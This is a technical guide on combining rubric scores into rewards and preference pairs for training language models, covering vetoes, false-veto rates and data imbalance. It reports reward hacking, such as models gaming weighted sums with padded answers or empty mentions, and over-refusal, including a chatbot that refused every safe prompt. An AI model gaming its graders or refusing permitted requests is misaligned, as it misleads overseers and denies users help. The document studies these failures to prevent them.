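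This beat a single weighted sum for all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested, averaged over five runs:

| Model size (parameters) | Fixed sum | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains of 0.011 to 0.026 are modest but consistent. Lan and colleagues explain them by arguing that averaging smooths out differences, which makes good answers harder to tell from mediocre ones. When they sampled 16 answers to each prompt, the variance of the combined reward was 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. However, the training algorithm they describe divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, so a smaller spread alone shouldn't weaken the signal. A more likely benefit is that while only accuracy earns a reward, a model can't make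 up for poor accuracy with easy points for completeness.

The order of the classes affected the results, so setting priorities meant choosing a schedule instead of weights. Lan and colleagues added a search that tries each class on a sample of the data before every stage and continues with the most successful one. With a sample of 30% of the data, the score of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.712 to 0.746, and training took about 30% longer. The search could have skipped a class but used all five equally often, so the improvement came from their order.

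## Rules that override all other scores

With a weighted sum, an answer that fails an important criterion can earn the lost points back on easier ones. This compensation is unacceptable for some rules. For example, an answer that contains working malware shouldn't beat a safe one because it is clear, polite and well formatted.

Suppose a rubric has one safety criterion with a weight of 4 and several others with a total weight of 8. An unsafe answer that meets all the others scores 8/12. A safe answer that earns 3 points from the others scores 7/12 and loses. With a safety weight of 6, the safe answer would win by 9/14 to 8/14, but a safe answer that earned only 1 point from the others would still lose. A safe answer is guaranteed to beat an unsafe one only if safety weighs more than 8, the combined weight of the other criteria.

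Rubrics seldom give one criterion enough weight to override all the others. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses weights from 1 to 5 and about seven criteria per question. With seven positively weighted criteria, any six have a combined weight of at least 6, so no single criterion can outweigh the rest.

A large weight may also fail when the grader returns continuous scores. Fan and colleagues showed that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between answers that meet it and answers that don't. A safety criterion with a weight of 9 and a gap of 10 contributes 90 points, while others with a total weight of 8 and gaps of 30 contribute up to 240. An enormous weight, however, magnifies meaningless differences. If safety has a weight of 100 and two harmless answers get safety probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, the difference is worth 2 points, enough to outweigh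 a real difference in accuracy.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the safety-first preference that a weighted sum is meant to imitate. Someone with this preference compares the probability of safety, and considers everything else only if those probabilities are equal. The paper proves that representing this preference requires two separate numbers, compared in order. A judge with an imperfect grader also needs a threshold, so that scores of 0.99 and 0.97 both count as safe.

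### Writing the veto

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, write a hard veto as a product:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y)\prod_{k \in H} s_k(y)$$

Here r(y) is the share of all criteria that answer y meets, H is the set of hard rules, and s_k(y) is 1 if the answer obeys rule k and 0 if it breaks it. Breaking any hard rule makes the score zero. In the example above, the unsafe answer falls from 8/12 to 0 and the safe one keeps its 7/12. The hard rules also count towards r(y), so an answer that obeys them all scores above zero even if it meets no other criterion.

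Multiplying an answer's score by zero to veto it is only reliable when scores can't be negative. If a rubric subtracts points for faults, a compliant answer might score −0.1 and lose to a vetoed answer at 0.

A first-stage filter avoids this problem. The judge checks the hard rules first, and any answer that passes beats any answer that fails. The judge uses the weighted sum only to rank answers that pass. If only one answer passes, the label is already settled, so the judge doesn't have to grade the remaining criteria.

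*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) extends this priority to every dimension. The project labelled pairs of answers to legal questions, each supplied with retrieved documents. If the documents contained the answer, the judge compared the responses on whether they attempted the question, then on support from the documents, then on correctness, and finally on completeness. The first difference decided the label. If the documents didn't contain the answer, the judge preferred a response that declined to answer and ignored everything else. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner and the judge discarded the other 2,380 as ties. This method needs coarse verdicts, because if the judge had scored support on a 100-point scale, two answers would almost never tie and correctness would hardly ever count.

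Yu and colleagues use a gentler version in their system for questions about images. An answer gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise it keeps its weighted sum. Separate checks also give zero for repetition loops, mixed languages and excessive length. The rule for essential criteria is stricter than it looks because the system first rescales each criterion's scores within a group of answers, so only the best score in the group counts as fully met. An answer that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria can therefore get zero if other answers score higher on both. This would be a bad rule for labelling pairs, where a veto should depend on an answer's content and not on the other answers.

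Another option is to withhold only the credit that depends on a failed criterion. For example, if a medical answer recommends the wrong drug, it shouldn't gain points for stating that drug's dose correctly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of these dependencies for each rubric and uses it to adjust the grader's scores before adding them up. The answer can still earn points for unrelated criteria it meets, but this method requires identifying the dependencies first.

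### An experiment on medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, is the most detailed study of compensation. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions by direct reward and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and easy to find. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

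Training with an ordinary weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Two model judges that compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide.

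The researchers then changed how the judge combined the criteria. A language model sorted each checklist of 20 to 30 items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group counts only if the answer meets everything in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

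G_k is a group of criteria, W_k is their total weight, and q_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i. The full method also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names an error that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. In practice, the judge reads the paragraph and returns one verdict for the group.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
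|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria × 3 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups, rewritten with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
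| One group for the whole checklist | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points without lowering coverage, but the model's answers were still far less appropriate than before training. One reason is that the group scores are added together, so a model can still make up for failing one group by completing another. The trained model's answers were also still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

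### Why the sum had this effect

Let p_i be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i. Under a weighted sum, raising p_i always pays the same amount, which is the criterion's share of the total weight. A correct decision about urgency may pay no more than a reminder to drink water, though the reminder is much easier to learn. Under grouping, if the criteria are independent, the payment is

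$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \in G_k,\, j \ne i} p_j$$

In a rubric of 20 equally weighted criteria, four of them in one group, meeting any criterion adds 0.05 to a summed score. With grouping, the four criteria score only if all of them are met. If the model meets each of the other three 30% of the time, meeting the fourth adds an average of only 0.2 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.005. If it meets each of them 95% of the time, meeting the fourth adds 0.17. The model therefore gains most by finishing a nearly complete group, and very little by meeting isolated criteria.

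The researchers checked these incentives before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows the average change in reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
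| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the scores are summed, an answer scores higher if it drops its key recommendation and names one more item. Even with failure clauses, deleting the key recommendation lowers the score by only 2.2 points. Many of the untrained model's answers may have already failed the relevant group, so they had no points left to lose in it.

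### What the controls rule out

Length alone doesn't explain the fall, since halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. A penalty for moving away from the starting model restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. GPT-5.6 Luna graded the same answers and ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek, though it put the groups in their original wording slightly above the rewritten ones.

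Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, but that test is weaker than it sounds. In a checklist of 30 items with equal starting weights, each critical criterion would weigh 3, while the non-critical ones would weigh about 20 together. A weight of 3 is far too low to guarantee that a response failing a critical criterion scores below one that meets them all.

The results also only weakly support a strict veto, because partial credit within groups and a single overall mark both did about as well as the all-or-nothing groups. The improvement seems to come from dropping the practice of scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results, as the paper acknowledges.

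The effect also varied by subject. On four general criteria for appropriateness, training with a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Medical checklists often give credit for mentioning something, while the science criteria require derivations.

All these training runs used direct reward rather than preference pairs. The closest evidence is a control model fine-tuned to imitate answers, each chosen from six for its highest rubric score. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness, above the untrained model, and matched the grouped method on HealthBench. Choosing among finished answers by rubric score therefore doesn't necessarily cause the collapse, although the quality of the six answers must also have mattered. The control model's scores fell more than the others' on some tests outside medicine.

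### Measuring the veto separately

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes Rubicon, an Ant Group system with over 10,000 rubrics. Rubicon adds four devices to the weighted sum of scores: vetoes, diminishing returns, terms for criteria that reinforce or undermine each other, and a rescaling that widens the gaps between high scores. One veto gives zero to an answer that opens by praising the user's question or that praises itself. The model's average over seven tests rose from 65.3 to 70.5 after training. Huang and colleagues say the filter against such tricks made longer training possible, but they report no run that removes only the veto.

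Tian and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images, scoring its answers against criteria marked essential, important, optional or pitfall. A pitfall is a common mistake, such as describing an object that isn't in the picture. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria. Adding rubrics to a reward for correct answers raised the average score on general and academic tests from 66.25 to 68.04, but no comparison isolates the effect of the pitfall rule.

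The choice of which criteria act as vetoes is also odd. According to the instructions for writing these rubrics, an answer that violates an essential criterion is functionally useless, yet it loses only that criterion's share of the points. An answer that falls into a pitfall loses all its points, even though pitfalls have the smallest weights.

*CARE* does measure the veto. Its hard rules forbid specific tricks that the model in training has used to gain points, such as writing Python code when the user asked for a sports broadcast script. Li, Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with these rules as vetoes, and again with the same kind of rules counted in the average:

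| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric only | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Rules against tricks, in the average | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Rules against tricks, as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| As vetoes, written without a reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto beat the average on all three tests, by modest margins. The judge normally compares the model's answer with a good reference answer before deciding that it has found a trick. Stronger models agreed with 95.2% of its decisions when it had the reference and 65.3% when it didn't. The model trained using the judge without a reference (last row) did worse on two of the three tests than one trained with no vetoes. Li, Song and colleagues point out that a veto magnifies the effect of a badly specified rule. These are also direct-reward results, and they concern tricks rather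 than dangerous content.

### The cost of false vetoes

A wrongly applied veto ranks an answer below every answer that passes, whereas a mistake on an ordinary criterion takes off only a few points. The risk of a wrong veto grows quickly with the number of vetoes. If each of ten vetoes misfires independently on 2% of answers that break no veto rule, the judge wrongly rejects 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of those answers. If each misfires on 5%, the judge rejects about 40%.

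| Misfires per veto | Clean answers struck out | Clean pairs with one answer struck out | Clean pairs with both struck out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 18% | 30% | 3% |
| 5% | 40% | 48% | 16% |

When vetoes misfire on only one answer in a clean pair, the misfire decides the label. If misfires are unrelated to quality, half of those labels are wrong. With ten vetoes that each misfire independently on 2% of clean answers, that is about 15% of all clean pairs. If real violations are rare, most rejections can also be mistakes. For example, if ten answers in 1,000 break a rule and the judge rejects all ten, it also rejects about 181 clean ones, so about 19 in 20 rejections are wrong. Grader errors tend to fall on the same answers, which lowers these figures. If all ten vetoes misfired on the same answers, the judge would reject only 2% of clean answers.

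Some criteria have misfire rates far above 5%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the addition of a criterion requiring answers to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of these failures and found 52% of them unwarranted. If the criterion had been a veto, it would have wrongly rejected about 28% of all answers. It was instead an ordinary part of the weighted sum, and adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 despite these errors.

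A team should measure each veto's misfire rate on clean answers, because overall accuracy is a poor guide to that rate. Even if a veto never misfires on n clean answers, its true misfire rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 clean answers with no misfires. The 518 answers in Mu and colleagues' gold set could at best have shown a rate below 0.6%, and ten vetoes at that rate could still reject about 6% of clean answers.

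The judge can also require stronger evidence before it applies a veto, for example a 95% probability of a violation or a second grader's agreement. The second grader adds little computation because it checks only answers that the first would veto, but it helps less when both make the same mistakes. Both requirements also let more real violations through.

A judge needs a separate rule for technical failures. Tian and colleagues don't count a failed call to the grader as a violation, so a network error can't disqualify a good answer. But if the failed call was checking a safety rule, a dangerous answer could win. A judge that labels pairs can drop the pair when a call fails.

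### How a veto can reward refusing

A refusal contains no harmful content, so a veto on harmful content misfires only on answers that try to help. Suppose a user asks how to store bleach safely, and the judge compares a refusal with a useful answer that includes a warning about mixing chemicals. If the judge mistakes the warning for instructions, the refusal wins automatically. Across thousands of prompts, such labels train a model to over-refuse.

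A safety rule that overrides all other scores is equivalent to an unlimited safety weight. Mu and colleagues saw more over-refusal when they multiplied their hand-set safety weights by ten.

One remedy is a second veto that rejects any refusal of a request that the routing step has marked for compliance. In the bleach example, the judge would then reject both answers, one by mistake and one correctly, and drop the pair instead of recording a wrong preference. This also gives some protection against routing errors. If the router wrongly marks a malware request for compliance, the second veto rejects the refusal, but the first still rejects the answer containing malware. A third answer could still avoid both vetoes by changing the subject, so the ordinary criteria still have to penalise irrelevance.

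### When both answers break a hard rule

If both answers break an overriding rule, the product formula gives both zero. It is usually safest to drop the pair, because direct preference optimization is designed to raise the probability of whichever answer the judge prefers. If one answer contains complete malware and the other contains half of it, preferring the second could still teach the model to write malware. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* prevents this by requiring the preferred answer to reach a basic level of correctness and the rejected one to have a definite flaw.

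If both answers to a prompt keep getting vetoed, the team can generate more answers or write a compliant one. Dropping every such prompt would remove the requests that the model handles worst from the training data. Ranking two violations by severity makes more sense for a separate reward model, which has to score bad answers too. The team then needs written rules for which violations are worse.

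An answer that no rule covers is different from one that violates a rule, because the judge has no evidence that anything is wrong with it. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, five pairs contained at least one such answer. In three of them, no rule covered either answer. In the other two, one answer was a justified refusal and no rule covered the other. Treating the uncovered answer as a violation would have made the refusal the preferred answer, a preference that no rule supported.

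Using scores directly as rewards can cause a similar problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the items in each checklist into a single group, so an answer that failed any item scored zero. In about two-thirds of the sets of answers to the same prompt, every answer got the same reward. The training algorithm learns from differences within a set, so it learned nothing from those prompts.

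### Which rules deserve a veto

A useful way to test whether a rule should override all other scores is to try writing an answer that breaks the rule but is still better than a poor answer that obeys it. No answer that provides working malware can meet that standard, so the rule against malware should be a veto. Breaking a rule against citing a policy should only lower the score, because a user may have asked which policy applies, and an answer that cites it could easily be better.

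It is harder to decide whether factual accuracy should override all other scores. *Focal Reward* (2026) lists it among its "hard rules", along with safety and format, and scores each as 10 or 0. A 0 isn't necessarily a veto, since other scores can offset it in an average. If any factual error were a veto, one wrong date would put a long, excellent history of Rome below an empty answer. A narrower rule works better, such as one against giving a dangerous dose of a named drug.

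The grader must also be able to detect violations of an overriding rule reliably, preferably with code. This makes limits on repetition and length good candidates, but rules out broad qualities such as "appropriate" or "responsible" in most cases, even though they may be important. The rule must also always allow some compliant answer. A veto on giving any medical advice, for example, would rule out every useful reply to a question about a fever.

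The choice between a veto and a small deduction also depends on how training uses the score. Rubicon's veto on opening praise is reasonable when the score is used directly as the reward, because the model can quickly learn to leave out "Great question!" and keep the rest of the answer. In a fixed set of preference pairs, the same veto would rank an excellent answer that opens with those two words below a useless one that doesn't, and a small deduction is enough to separate two otherwise equal answers.

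## Building preference pairs and training on them

After the judge scores a set of answers, a team has to choose which two to pair. Where the answers come from matters just as much, because the model can only learn differences that exist between the two answers in a pair.

### Where the answers come from

One option is to collect answers from several models. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how UltraFeedback drew four answers to each prompt from a pool of 17 models. A dataset from Intel paired an answer by GPT-4 with one by the weaker LLaMA-13B and always marked GPT-4's as preferred. Answers from several models cover a wide range of quality and style, but they may not include the mistakes that the model in training tends to make. A model's writing style can also reveal which answer is marked as preferred.

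Wang and colleagues showed that this can make models less safe. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts, changing only the source of the answers. The source made almost no difference on general tests, but it had a large effect on safety. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, succeeded far more often against models trained with GPT-4o's answers as winners and their own as losers than against models trained on their own answers for both. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell winners from losers. The models had probably learned to recognise GPT-4o's style rather than what makes an answer safe.

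Sampling from the model in training removes this clue and shows the judge the model's real errors. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared this with using UltraFeedback's answers. One preference model labelled both sets. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length:

| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback's answers | The model's own answers |
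|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three models, gained most from training on its own answers. Zephyr needed to train on other models' answers first. After one round on UltraFeedback's answers, a second round on its own answers raised Zephyr to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on UltraFeedback's. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs variety early in training and quality later. A weak model may never write a good answer to a hard prompt, so pairs made only from its own answers may not include one.

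Adding one answer from a stronger model can fill this gap, if the judge can score it below the other answers. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) studied Direct Nash Optimization, a method that repeatedly samples answers, scores them and trains on the resulting pairs. Llama 3.1 8B wrote five answers to each prompt and GPT-4o added a sixth. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o was 43.9%, compared with 37.0% without GPT-4o's answers and 35.2% when those answers were always counted as winners. By the third round, the small model's answers beat GPT-4o's in more pairs than they lost. However, GPT-4o was the judge in training and testing, and without the length adjustment the three win rates were within about a percentage point.

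The last option is to have a model write answers to order, as Mu and colleagues did for the four-answer sets they used to fit their weights. They used their graders and other filters to check that each answer had the intended traits, and regenerated any that didn't. This method supplies examples of faults that a model rarely commits on its own, but only faults that someone thought to request. An insult that the grader can't detect will also fail the check, so it will never appear in the set as an insult. Mu and colleagues also used the ideal answers as examples for the model to imitate, and the same method could supply preference pairs. A team could take most of its pairs from the model's own answers and use made-to-order ones for rare faults.

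### Five filters

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* samples 32 answers to each prompt, which makes 496 possible pairs. A judge scores every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, three times over, and takes the median. Five filters then choose the pairs:

1. The preferred answer must get full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit. Answers with repetition loops or mixed languages can't win.
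2. The rejected answer must fail an essential criterion or get only partial credit on two.
3. The difference between the two total scores must reach a minimum, which was 5 points in the experiments.
4. Of the pairs that remain, the four with the largest differences go into the dataset.
5. No answer may appear in more than two pairs.

The first two filters exclude pairs in which both answers are bad or both are good. The limit on reuse stops one unusually good or bad answer from dominating the set of pairs. Without it, the four pairs with the largest differences might all include the same terrible answer.

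The researchers removed or changed the filters in turn and trained a model each time. These are average scores on their own benchmark:

| Pairs used for training | Score |
|---|---|
| All five filters | 61.0 |
| Random pairs above the minimum difference | 60.8 |
| Pairs with the smallest differences above the minimum | 60.0 |
| No limit on reuse | 59.3 |
| No conditions on the preferred and rejected answers | 58.4 |

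The conditions on the two answers matter most. Among pairs that meet these conditions and the minimum difference, choosing those with the largest differences is hardly better than choosing at random.

A separate test on questions about diagrams and charts compared these rubric filters with a simpler method that made pairs by checking only whether the final answer was correct. Both methods used the model's own answers. The model averaged 81.1 before training, 82.7 after training with the rubric filters, and 75.8 after training with the simpler method. A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, which the simpler method would then mark as preferred.

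### A worked example

Suppose a judge gives four answers to a prompt the scores 0.90, 0.75, 0.70 and 0, the last because of a veto. Call them A, B, C and D. The team requires a difference of at least 0.20:

| Pair | Difference | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.15 | no |
| A over C | 0.20 | yes |
| B over C | 0.05 | no |
| A over D | 0.90 | yes |
| B over D | 0.75 | yes |
| C over D | 0.70 | yes |

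Four of the six pairs survive, and three of them involve D, the vetoed answer, so training on this set mostly teaches the model not to write answers like D. Only the pair that prefers A to C contains any information about what makes a compliant answer good, and it only just qualifies. If the judge had given A a score of 0.89, all the remaining pairs would involve D.

The other filters can narrow the set further. A limit of two uses per answer removes C over D. If C meets every essential criterion and lacks only some optional details, it has no real fault, so A over C is also removed. Both remaining pairs concern the veto. If the team also wants to teach quality, it can allow one vetoed pair per prompt and choose the others from compliant answers, with a lower minimum difference.

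How much the vetoed pairs dominate depends on the stage of training. In direct preference optimization, the strength of a pair's push is

$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Here m measures how far the model has moved toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one since training began. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, m starts at zero for every pair, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. The judge's score difference doesn't enter the formula. In the example, three-quarters of the total weight falls on pairs with D at first. Once the model has separated one of these easy pairs by m = 3, its weight is only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a pair the model hasn't yet learned, so further computation on the easy pair is mostly wasted.

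A minimum difference also does not protect against a false veto. If D was really the best of the four answers, three of the four labels are wrong, and those three have the largest differences. The limit on reuse reduces the wrong labels to two, and having a second grader confirm each veto could remove more.

### Close pairs, noisy labels and ties

The opposite risk is a set full of close pairs, in which small grading errors decide the winner. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, a pair with a true difference of 0.05 gets the wrong label 36% of the time. The rate is 14% for a difference of 0.15 and 8% for 0.20. Close pairs are common. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that about half of the pairs in two popular datasets had scores less than one point apart.

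Pang and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score difference. The set with the largest differences gave the best results and the one with the smallest gave the worst. Wrong labels are one possible cause. Another is that the direct preference optimization objective depends only on the gap between two probabilities, so training can make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. This seems to happen more when the answers are nearly identical. Pang and colleagues got better results when they used the close pairs only to train the model to imitate the preferred answer, ignoring the rejected one. This is often reasonable because both answers may be good.

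Raising the minimum difference has much less effect when the set already contains plenty of clear pairs. Tsai and colleagues tried five minimums on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Minimum difference | Pairs kept | Average score of rejected answers | Win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
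| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences in win rate may be noise. Training on 1,815 pairs worked about as well as training on 148,764, although a limit on training steps may have limited the gains from the larger sets. The strictest filter also left rejected answers so poor that the model may seldom write anything like them. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) gives another reason to avoid extremes. With 200 answers to each prompt, pairing an answer about two standard deviations above the average score with one about two below gave a win rate about 3 points higher than pairing the best with the worst, perhaps because the very worst answers were broken.

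A filter can also use individual criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* kept the 40% of pairs with the greatest difference on at least one criterion. This selects pairs with a clear contrast, but it can keep two answers with nearly equal totals if one is much more accurate and the other much clearer. The label then depends on the weights, so such pairs need the sensitivity check described earlier. To reduce random error, the project averaged 25 judge scores for each checklist item, which made judging the slowest part of the process.

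Ties are frequent when a rubric has only a few yes-or-no criteria. Breaking them with a coin toss or a rule such as "prefer the shorter answer" would create false preferences. Most systems drop ties, which is safe, but the reward model then never learns that two different styles are equally good. An alternative is to enter each tied pair twice, once in each order, so that the combined loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. This suits real ties, such as two polite refusals with different wording, but not pairs where the judge abstained because no rule applied.

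### How a model learned to refuse everything

Mu and colleagues ran into a different problem with their human-labelled data, though the individual labels may all have been right. Labellers collected and rated four answers to each safety prompt, and the researchers used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and then a chatbot. The chatbot got a perfect score for safety but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation.

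The reward model scored refusals of safe prompts almost as highly as helpful answers because of the choice of answers that labellers compared. Only a third of the data for safe prompts contained a bad refusal, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. For example, if 900 prompts call for a refusal and 900 for an answer, refusals are preferred on 900 prompts and rejected on only 300. On the other 600 safe prompts, labellers compared helpful answers with one another, which gave the reward model no information about refusing. It could therefore do well by scoring refusals highly whatever the prompt. The safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data.

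To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A second chatbot, trained on the corrected data, did not refuse everything. It is the human-data model that still refused 15.3% of harmless requests in the evaluation described earlier.

Mu and colleagues warn that synthetic labels need the same balance. A rule-based judge can label every pair correctly and still produce this failure, because it compares only the answers it receives. A model that rarely refuses safe prompts will give it few bad refusals to compare. Filters that drop pairs with small score differences can make the imbalance worse. On a malware request, a veto separates the refusal from the malware by a wide margin, so the filter keeps the pair. On a safe prompt, two helpful answers may differ by only 0.10, so the filter drops them, and the prompt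 stays in the data only if one of its answers was a refusal.

To find and correct imbalances in the filtered pairs, the team can count how often each trait appears in winners and losers for each type of prompt. If refusals win 900 times and lose 300 times, the team can write more bad refusals to serve as losers. The same count can reveal other shortcuts, such as apologies or bullet points that nearly always appear in the winner.

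### What a pair leaves out

A preference label records only which of two answers ranked higher, so in the worked example A over C and A over D get the same label, even though one reflects a modest difference in quality and the other a veto.

When human labellers disagree, the split between them gives some indication of how much better one response is, because a larger majority implies a larger gap in scores under the Bradley-Terry formula. A judge with fixed rules gives the same verdict on a pair every time, so a slight advantage and an enormous one both look like 100% agreement. No finite gap fits 100% agreement under the formula, so the gap keeps growing until training stops.

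One way to keep the size is to train toward a probability instead of a winner. The exact version of Direct Nash Optimization works like this, while the practical version that Tsai and colleagues tested uses ordinary labels. Applied to the judge's scores s_A and s_B, the target and the penalty would be

$$p = \sigma\big(k(s_A - s_B)\big), \qquad L = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Here m is the gap between the trained model's own scores for the two answers, and k is a constant the team chooses. The penalty is lowest when m equals k times the judge's gap. With k = 5, the target probability is 73% for preferring A over C and 99% for preferring A over D. A gap on a rubric isn't a measured probability, so k is partly a guess.

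No setting of k preserves a true veto. If a reward model learns to subtract 4 points for malware and add 1 point for each of five good qualities, a response containing malware with all five qualities scores 1, while a curt refusal with none scores 0. The good qualities compensate for the malware, even though every label in the training data ranked the malware last.

Preference pairs also don't record the reason for the verdict. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* acknowledges that its detailed criteria only help to choose pairs and never reach the model directly. If response B is more accurate than response C but less concise, the model can learn which difference mattered only from many other pairs.

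### Direct reward or a reward model

These losses are the main argument for using the rules directly as reward. If the chatbot refuses a safe prompt during training, the judge penalises that refusal immediately, even if no dataset includes one. Rule changes also take effect at once, without new pairs or a new reward model. The mix of prompts still matters. When Mu and colleagues raised the share of prompts that call for a soft refusal, the style of those refusals improved, and changing the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to safe ones shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal.

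The first reason to train a reward model is that it reduces the number of calls to a large model. Mu and colleagues' grader checks up to 18 propositions per answer. At 15 checks each, scoring a million answers during reinforcement learning takes 15 million calls. Labelling 50,000 pairs of answers takes 1.5 million, after which a much smaller reward model can score each new answer in one pass.

A reward model can also learn qualities that nobody wrote a rule for. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million selected pairs. The best averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, while GPT-4o, judging answers directly, averaged 70.4. This shows that a small model can learn a great deal from well-chosen pairs. It doesn't show that reward models beat rule-based judges, because GPT-4o is now an old model and didn't have a detailed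 rule set.

The pairs had to be selected, because adding 12 million unselected ones brought almost no improvement. In a smaller experiment, filtering with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. Human and machine labels can easily go into one dataset for training a reward model, because they have the same format.

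A team can use rules and human labels together. Mu and colleagues had a reward model, trained on human safety data, that made their chatbot over-refuse. When they added their rule scores to it, the share of harmless prompts that the chatbot refused fell by 16 percentage points.

### Checks on held-out pairs

Mu and colleagues discovered the refusal failure only after a full run of reinforcement learning. The problem was plain when they later compared the average scores for helpful answers and refusals on safe prompts. A test on held-out pairs could have caught it earlier.

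The basic measure is ranking error, which is how often the reward puts a worse answer above the ideal one on held-out prompts. Mu and colleagues also used it to compare graders. It doesn't count mistakes in ranking two flawed answers. The team should hold out whole prompts for this test, not individual pairs. If the training data ranks answer A over C and the test ranks A over D for the same prompt, the reward model has already been trained to prefer A.

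A single average can hide a disaster. If safety pairs make up 1% of the test, a reward model that gets all of them wrong loses only one point of overall accuracy. The test therefore needs separate results for the distinctions that matter:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What an error would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful answer to a safe prompt | A polite refusal | The chatbot may over-refuse |
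| A curt refusal of a malware request | Clear, well-formatted malware | Style can outweigh the veto |
| A plain refusal | A refusal that criticises the user | The chatbot may lecture people |
| A short, complete answer | The same answer with padding | The chatbot may become wordy |

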